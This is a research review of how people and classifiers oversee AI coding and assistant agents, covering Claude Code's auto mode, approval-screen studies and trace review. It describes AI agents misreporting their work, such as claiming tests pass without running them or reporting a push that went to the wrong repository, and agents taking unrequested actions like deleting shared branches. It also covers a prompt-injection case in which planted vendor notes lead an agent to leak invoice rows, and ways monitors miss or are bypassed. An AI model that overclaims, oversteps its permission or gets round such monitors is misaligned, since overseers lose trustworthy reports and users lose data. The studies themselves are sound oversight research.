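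Michael and Roesner could not inspect the products' internals, the products change often, and a walkthrough cannot measure how often an agent skips a question. But a single unrequested action is enough to show that a setting does not match its name. Only six of the 21 academic proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Eleven define their rules formally, but none proves that the code enforcing them is correct.

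## Claude Code: from asking the user each time to asking a classifier first

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a programmer's terminal or code editor, where it reads and changes a project's files and runs commands. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) describes the original design, in which the program asked the user to approve every file write and shell command. The type of action triggered the request, so a command that ran the project's tests needed the same approval as one that wiped a database. The user reviewing these requests also owned the task and wanted it finished.

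Anthropic has since published figures on how this gate performed, first to explain why it built a replacement and later to justify making that replacement the default.

### What users did with the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Neither gives the period covered or the number of prompts, so the rise may only reflect a different way of counting.

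A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it edits anything, and that contrast is stronger evidence. Some of those rejections are only requests for revision, though, since the "no" option sends Claude back to planning with the user's comments. Users also usually have an opinion on a plan, because they see one per task and it describes the goal in prose.

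The settings files are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which tells Claude Code to run matching commands without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow everything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it does not say whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing an interpreter is hardly more restrictive than allowing any shell command, because a Python script can do anything a shell command can. 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, so those sessions would have had no review without a classifier.

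Practitioners describe their own reviewing more favorably. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Nobody compared these self-reports with what the same people clicked.

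### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026, at first on Team plans, where an administrator had to approve it. In this mode a second AI model, the classifier, answers in the user's place. Each action passes through up to three tiers.

The first tier lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, along with actions that match the user's own allow-rules. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules, because a rule that allows all Python commands, for example, would let the most damaging ones skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as one for the test command, stay in force. The second tier lets through edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier in the third tier, including shell commands, web requests, external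 tools and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier makes one or two passes. In the first, the model gives a yes-or-no answer under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it does not flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason before answering, and this second answer decides. This saves money because most actions need only the short answer, and the second pass can reuse most of the computation from the first.

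In one incident that Anthropic logged internally, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in the code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a shell command to delete them. As a shell command, it goes to the classifier, which blocks it because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. In general, the classifier treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

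The agent then receives the denial and the reason as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove. Auto mode differs from an ordinary approval gate because the first response to a risky proposal goes to the agent, and the run continues.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. Approving the action resumes auto mode. Because the pause depends on the number of blocks, a single attempt to delete a production database doesn't trigger it. Claude Code denies the action, notifies the user and adds it to a list of recent blocks, where the user can overrule the classifier.

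Unattended runs have no user to ask, so in the March design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation as of late 2026, the agent keeps working after reaching a limit, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This makes long jobs less fragile but also less safe. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of passing each variant of a dangerous command, an agent that tried four variants would have a better than even chance of getting one through. Real variants resemble one another, so the true chance is probably lower, but the original limit stopped this kind of search.

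If the classifier returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code refuses the action as the safe default.

### What the classifier is shown

Claude Code deliberately limits the context in the classifier's review request. The request includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but leaves out the agent's own prose and the results the tools returned.

Claude Code removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. An agent about to delete a shared resource may already have written that the resource is surely its own, and a classifier that read this might be misled by it. Claude Code also removes tool results, because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions aimed at the agent. The classifier rarely needs such text to judge the action. For example, sending the project's passwords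 to an outside address is wrong even if a file told the agent to do it.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on a set of real dangerous actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The request to the classifier has to include the user's messages because they are the only evidence of consent.

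Because of this omission, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up. Similarly, it could not determine whether a command that discards uncommitted work would destroy a day's changes or nothing.

Later versions fill some of these gaps with facts that Claude Code collects itself. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the program checks the state of the repository and passes the result to the classifier. Before a push or a pull request, it looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since a routine upload can become a leak if the code goes to the wrong place. The classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions to Claude, and organisations can list the storage, code hosts and services they regard as their own. The classifier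 therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of this information. Designers of review requests for people could likewise have the program look up whatever it can instead of quoting the agent.

The classifier also enforces limits the user sets in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", it blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But it finds the ban by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, so the ban can be lost. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for a guarantee.

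### The first tests

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. Adding the second pass to the first cut false alarms from 8.5% of harmless calls to 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real dangerous actions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% is about nine actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

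In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the agent overwrites the branch's shared history, and the classifier treats the user's phrase as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to the current documentation, a user who wants to clear such a block must name the exact thing at risk, such as the branch, and the approval covers one action. Anthropic's August announcement gives no new miss rate for real actions of this kind.

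*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and measured a miss rate well above 17%. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, which is where the classifier is weakest, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary work. But much of the gap came from file edits, which the second tier lets through unchecked. Version control can undo an edit to a project file, but it can't undo what a deployment system does after reading the edited file. The classifier now reviews writes to a list of protected paths, as well as any commit or push that would change what a deployment exposes.

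### One planted command for each of 1,053 testers

The classifier's miss rate is hard to judge without the miss rate of the people it replaces. To measure both, Anthropic ran a large seeded test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

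The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
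| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows how little a person would add as a backstop behind the classifier. Testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 16 expected if the two kinds of miss were unrelated. Commands that looked acceptable to the classifier seem to have looked acceptable to people too. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 89.6% overall, hardly more than the classifier alone.

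Testers also got worse as prompts accumulated. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Turan's simulated reviewer lacked this kind of measurement, and the results don't fit Turan's assumption that a reviewer is perfect until a limit. Even fresh testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands, so approval fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Either they already had a habit of approving prompts or they could not judge the command. The decline may also partly reflect who was in the long sessions, since people who click quickly see more prompts.

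It is unclear how much of this carries over to a programmer at work. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, paid for the study and published it as part of the case for a change to the product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. The survey of automation bias described earlier found it mostly in studies whose participants, like these testers, had no stake in the outcome. A programmer with unsaved changes on her machine has a reason to read each request that the testers lacked, but she may also be in more of a hurry.

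Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people catch nearly all of them and others none, or whether everyone catches about one in seven. If a few people are reliable, a company could route its riskiest approvals to them. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the classifier is known to be weak on actions that look like reasonable next steps. There is no figure for how often people catch those.

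The study's largest gap is the missing false-alarm rate. The routing rule needs both d and f for the reviewer, but the study gives only d. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. In ordinary use people reject 3% of prompts, but some of those rejections are correct, so 3% is not a false-alarm rate. The classifier's 0.4% comes from Anthropic's employees, not from the testers' sessions.

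With these reservations, a rough calculation can compare the two designs for a hypothetical programmer whose agent makes 1,000 calls a week that would need approval, two of them dangerous. Under manual approval, she answers 1,000 prompts a week and, at the average tester's catch rate of 13.6%, stops one dangerous call in every seven or eight, or about one every four weeks. Under auto mode, the classifier stops about 1.8 dangerous calls a week and blocks four harmless ones, after each of which the agent has to try again. Her catch rate would have to be several times the average tester's for manual approval to be safer than auto mode, even without counting her time.

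Anthropic's other evidence comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The objection about artificial tasks doesn't apply here, but users choose their own mode, and Anthropic tells them to review changes to production systems by hand. If they follow that advice, manual sessions contain more work in which serious harm is possible, and would have a higher rate of harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at catching it.

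### A new default, and the advice to keep reviewing

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. On 22 October the company said most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. By late 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan and with every cloud provider. Organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, are an exception, and their sessions start in Manual mode. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode, and during them Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it.

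Anthropic has consistently advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice seems at odds with a study in which people caught 13.6%, but the two are consistent if a person who reads a handful of important commands does much better than a tester answering the fiftieth prompt. Anthropic's March post makes that distinction, and says that for someone who reads every command carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". This belief is reasonable, but nobody has tested it with planted commands. Switching to Manual mode also has a drawback, because the classifier no longer checks the action. A user can instead stay in auto mode and add "ask" rules for particular commands, such as every push, so that Claude Code prompts her before running them.

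Some customers keep human approval for similar actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each call by hand when a session can change live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, goes back to prompts when Claude comments on colleagues' code, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These choices don't depend on whether the command is technically dangerous. An awkward message to a colleague, for example, destroys no data, but the sender can't take it back.

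Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer had built his own version, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Auto mode asks the user only about repeated sensitive actions. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, which measures the relief to users but not the quality of the decisions.

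Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed with the central claim that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, but he noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). Outside firms that attacked auto mode on Anthropic's behalf reported few successes after improvements. Later in August, however, Willison relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim to have found an attack that usually gets past auto mode.

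### Rules that users write in advance

Users can also reduce prompts by deciding in advance. However, Claude Code users who write allow-rules to stop the prompts write very broad ones. An experiment with non-programmers found the opposite problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

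One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), and the software applied those rules.

| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent, including rule-writing |
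|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model decides or asks | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules were the worst protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 unrequested actions ran because of an "allow" rule. The clearest example is private information, which no task required. A "never" rule would not have interfered with any task, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They did not know what the tasks would require when they set the rule, so keeping the choice open was sensible.

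The difference from the first group, about 20 percentage points after adjustment, remained statistically significant when Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second did not. It is unclear why people with rules approved more. They saw only the actions they had marked "ask", and perhaps having set a rule made the remaining prompts feel already vetted. All three groups felt equally in control.

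The second group's results are more relevant to Claude Code than the study's headline result. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with three of the 11 necessary ones, but 46% of the unrequested actions still went ahead because people approved them. If the software had blocked these ten actions instead of asking, as auto mode does, it would have stopped every unrequested action but also the three necessary ones. Blocking some necessary actions is acceptable in auto mode because the agent can often find another way to do the task. This helps less when a consumer has asked for an airport ride and the agent refuses to book it.

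Yan's participants blocked 60% of unrequested actions when asked about each one, against 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, but the two tasks differ too much to compare directly. Yan's participants saw seven bad cases in 18, which keeps reviewers more alert than one in a long session, and each action was described in plain words with the recipient or the amount. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless, and nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The participants also had no money or messages of their own at stake. Experiments that vary the screen are needed to find out what the prompt should contain.

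Software could also infer the rules. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data they would let an assistant share in various situations, then trained a model to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% when it had no record of the person's earlier choices. Those choices came from a questionnaire in which people considered each case. Clicks on real prompts would be worse training data, because users click through familiar prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and a system trained on those approvals would learn to approve.

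Refusals are hard to interpret too, since an agent may try another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends two separate answers, one that refuses only this command and one that rules out the whole approach. Auto mode's instruction not to work around a block is a step toward this, but it works only if the agent complies.

### Publishing how often reviewers miss

Anthropic's tester study is unusual because most organisations that rely on reviewers do not say how many planted errors those reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the AI safety company Apollo Research, proposes requiring AI companies to disclose this number. It covers the agents that these companies use for their own research, which other AI systems monitor and people check only occasionally. ("Handoff" here means the transfer of work from people to AI.)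 At Anthropic, the paper reports, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and people read about 50.

Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures. The first is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers identify. The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their live X-ray displays, and American clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose results only the examiner knows. Apollo has run such tests on automatic reviewers, including auto mode, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers.

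The second measure is the time from an agent's action to the repair, split into the waits for a flag, a reviewer and a fix. In an incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A company that reported only its reviewers' response time would leave out most of that delay.

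Each measure covers a weakness in the other. As Pistillo and colleagues word the first measure, a flaw seems to count as caught if a monitor flags it, even if no person ever opens the flag. Under the second measure, that flaw would have an endless wait. At 50 reviews a week, a sudden batch of 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear, although the company would presumably add staff.

A useful test can be small. If reviewers catch 29 planted flaws out of 29, the company can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. Over a quarter, that would add about two cases a week to the 50. Some flaws must go straight into the reviewers' queue, to make sure they reach the reviewers, and others into the agents' work. The company should report the two results separately, because a good monitor could otherwise hide poor reviewing. Reviewers who suspect a test behave better than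 usual, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, so a published miss rate is probably lower than the real one.

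## What an approver is shown: four screens compared

Anthropic's testers approved commands that were visibly dangerous. Other requests are even harder to judge because nothing in their text is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in a vendor's note that the agent reads, and these lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

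The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who checks these points will approve the request, and the auditor will receive the rows that the user wanted to withhold. To see the problem, the reviewer must connect the instruction at the start, the copying in the middle and the attachment at the end. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

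### Four versions of one request

Hossain and colleagues built four approval screens to find out which information helps. The first gives a short description of the action, as a conventional prompt does. The second adds the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. The third adds the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent has done.

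The fourth screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contains the same facts as the third, arranged differently. The user's instruction is at the top, word for word. Below it, the history of the file sits next to the exact transfer the agent proposes. Directly above the buttons is a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction.

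Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media took part, 20 for each screen. After two practice rounds, each made 12 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps. This gave 960 decisions. For each screen, 120 were about legitimate requests and 120 were about unsafe ones, which broke the user's instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Comprehension questions right |
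|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Plus exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Plus instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 27 out of 120 between the first screen and the third, and the rearrangement removed another ten. Showing the exact arguments was worth the extra time, with 14 fewer unsafe approvals for about seven more seconds. But the arguments help only if the reviewer can tell from them what the action will do, and a shell command often doesn't show that.

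The third screen added both the instruction and the log, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. This matters because the median time rose by 15 seconds, and an instruction is often a single line while a log can run to a dozen entries. Hossain and colleagues did not test a screen with the exact arguments and the instruction but no log, though it would be easy to build. The instruction probably also helps some reviewers more than others. The volunteers had not written the instructions, and neither has a professional reviewer, but a user who typed "summary totals only" ten minutes ago may not need the reminder.

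The benefit of the rearrangement is uncertain. Each volunteer made 12 decisions and the same scenarios recurred, so the 960 answers are not independent. After adjusting for this in a statistical model, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the fourth screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the third. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be large, absent or slightly harmful. They did not preregister the study (publish their analysis plan before collecting the data), and they describe the results as exploratory. The evidence that the fourth screen is faster than the third is a little stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

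The rearranged screen made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the rearranged screen. If an agent copies rows into one file, merges that file into a second and converts the second into a third, one sentence about the result may be too short to convey the chain. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a small diagram of where the file came from, or a step-by-step derivation. Across all long workflows, volunteers gave fewer unsafe approvals with the rearranged screen (13 of 60) than with the log (20 of 60), but these groups are small and overlap.

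### What a fuller screen costs

Approvals of legitimate requests fell with each fuller screen, from 110 out of 120 to 103. In the routing rule, the fuller screens raise both the catch rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Half of the study's requests were bad, so its results don't show how much f matters.

Suppose instead that one request in 200 is unsafe, so that 1,000 requests contain five. At the rates in the study, reviewers with the short description would let through 2.75 of the five and refuse 83 legitimate requests. With the rearranged screen they would let through 1.2 and refuse 141. They would stop about 1.5 more unsafe actions, but they would also refuse 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours reading. Even without counting the reading time, the rearranged screen is better only if an unsafe action does about 38 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one.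 A leak of invoice data may well be that harmful, but most unsafe file edits are not.

These rates would change in practice. People who rarely meet a bad request are likely to approve more readily, which would lower both d and f, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Their volunteers also found the fuller screens more tiring. On a standard workload questionnaire, the short description scored 27.3 and the two screens with full evidence scored 44.3 and 43.0. A fuller screen is practical for a few consequential actions a day, but with hundreds of prompts in a session it would probably speed up approval fatigue.

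### The recorder that supplies the facts

Hossain and colleagues derive the fourth screen from four principles:

1. Show the user's restriction in the user's own words, so that the reviewer doesn't judge the action against a memory of it.
2. Show the tool, the file and the recipient that will actually be used, as the software recorded them and not as the agent describes them. Check again if they change after the review, as the digest in the refund example does.
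3. State the combined effect of the proposed action and the earlier steps in one place.
4. Link every claim to the log entries behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

All four depend on a source of facts that the agent can't influence. A recorder outside the agent logs each tool call with its actual arguments and effects. A second component tracks the ancestry of every file. When the agent writes a new file after reading k inputs, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

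ancestry(new file) ⊇ ancestry(input 1) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(input k)

The symbol ⊇ means "contains at least". The agent read raw invoice rows to produce report.csv, so those rows stay in the file's ancestry whatever the agent later calls the file. The rule is deliberately cautious and applies even when none of an input's content reached the new file.

A permitted file of totals also comes from the raw rows, since totals are sums of rows, so ancestry alone can't distinguish it from the forbidden file. The monitor, which compares the proposed action with the user's restriction, has to check how the agent derived the file. A reviewer who reads that an attachment comes from raw rows needs to open the log entry to learn whether the agent copied the rows or added them up. Some of the legitimate requests that volunteers refused may have been of this kind, though Hossain and colleagues do not report the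 reasons for refusals.

For each proposed action the monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, when the record is incomplete, "unknown". In the experiment with volunteers, the statements on the screen were assumed to be correct. A separate test ran the monitor on 120 violating and 120 legitimate cases. These were scripted variants of 24 templates, so they were less varied than 240 independent cases would be. The monitor flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On the legitimate cases it raised five false alarms and returned two unknowns. It caught 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. The cumulative figure dropped to 60.0% without the ancestry links, to 20.0% without any memory of earlier steps, and to 63.8% when the recorder missed part of what happened. Such gaps in the record are likely in a company where agents use dozens of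 tools.

The monitor's errors reduce the value of the screen. Volunteers who saw a correct statement refused 75.8% of unsafe requests. If reviewers caught none of the violations that the monitor failed to flag, they would refuse 0.892 × 0.758, or 67.6%, of unsafe requests overall, about the same as the 67.5% that reviewers refused with the plain log and no monitor. This is the worst case, since reviewers would still see the instruction and the history and could catch some of those violations. But the rearranged screen's advantage is small enough that a mediocre monitor could cancel it.

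The software can also act on the monitor's verdict without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this on agents built on two small open models, blocking every violation and every unknown. In 120 attacked runs per model, the number of unsafe actions that went through fell from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. By these figures, the monitor alone did better than the volunteers with the best screen, although the cases were different. Hossain and colleagues propose letting the software decide the clear cases, sending the unknowns to a person and telling that person what evidence is missing. This works only if software can evaluate the restriction, as it can with "summary totals only", whereas a person would still have to judge "nothing that would embarrass us".

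### Checking a finished job from its trace

A reviewer may also come back to a finished job and have to decide whether the result is right. The usual evidence is a *trace*, the record of the steps the agent took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use traces in Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for watching and steering an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI lists each planned step and action, with summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

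In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. The agent and participant together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart held two. The participant read the log and believed it.

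Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Some checked it only when the final answer looked odd, which would not catch a plausible estimate of a ticket price. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three shorter presentations of finished jobs. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes and arrows. The *citation* design gave the answer with a brief justification, whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. The *specification* design listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one fulfilled, and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests. It left out the sequence of steps.

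| Design | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each design had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier tasks. The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart encourages this, because a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step correctly. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and one ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had failed to find. But the specification gave people no sense of the order of events, and they went back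 to the full trace more often than with the other designs.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong.

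Participants took 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the standard one, though with so few people the interval around this effect includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the standard interface. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that they had rejected with the standard one. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the standard one.

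By contrast, volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy better with the Cumulative Consent Ledger than with the plain log. One likely reason is that the ledger's statements were built on what a recorder had observed, and in the experiment they were right. In the Magentic-UI studies, the researchers prepared the summaries by hand but followed the agent's trace even where it was mistaken, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. Hossain and colleagues want a follow-up experiment with deliberately wrong summaries, and the Magentic-UI result suggests how it might turn out. The comparison is loose, because the ledger volunteers judged single actions and the Magentic-UI participants judged answers to research questions. The Magentic-UI participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the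 interfaces.

### Whether the agent's own summary is evidence

Many reviewers see the agent's own report of its work instead of a log or ledger. This is usually what a programmer reads after leaving a coding agent to work on a task for an hour. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, which contain 355,942 tool calls. The average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in its session. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 at reconstructing which types of action had taken place, where 1 is a perfect match.

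A low share is partly unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report four claims, and a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. It is more troubling that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled that plan (the correlation was 0.55). When an agent had followed its plan, its report tended to track the log. The measure is coarse, with four claims per report, and it covers the order and type of actions, not whether the report described the result correctly. Even so, this means a report is least reliable as a history when the work did not go as intended, which is when a reviewer most needs one.

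Some claims had no support in the log. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, it claimed a push to the shared repository, but the log ended with a status check. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports by hand against the preceding records and found that 37.2% had at least one claim the records contradicted or did not support. The sessions come from the same public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently.

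In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Agents often make such claims after doing real work. In one case an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. In another, the agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. A reviewer who asked for evidence in either case could have received a true test result that did not support the claim.

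An agent's admission of failure is more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 cases, the true rate of false admissions could still be above one in ten, but a reviewer can act on "I could not finish this" and should ask for proof of "finished". According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic warns in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

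Omissions can mislead a reviewer as much as false claims. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A model answered 92.7% correctly from the full record, 73.6% from everything the terminal had displayed, and 52.0% from the agent's reports alone. In one task on the web framework Django, the agent found that its change could crash the site for some users who changed their password and then returned on another device, but its reports left this out.

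The reports usually mentioned the subject but gave too little detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact did not improve the readers' answers, but adding the evidence raised their scores by about 19 points. The readers were models, and a person who knows the project would fill some gaps from memory. But a person would also be unlikely to read the 25,000 characters of terminal output that the 73.6% score required. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so a screen that lets the reviewer question the agent could recover much of the lost information. However, the reviewer would have to know what to ask, and wouldn't ask about a crash they had no reason to suspect.

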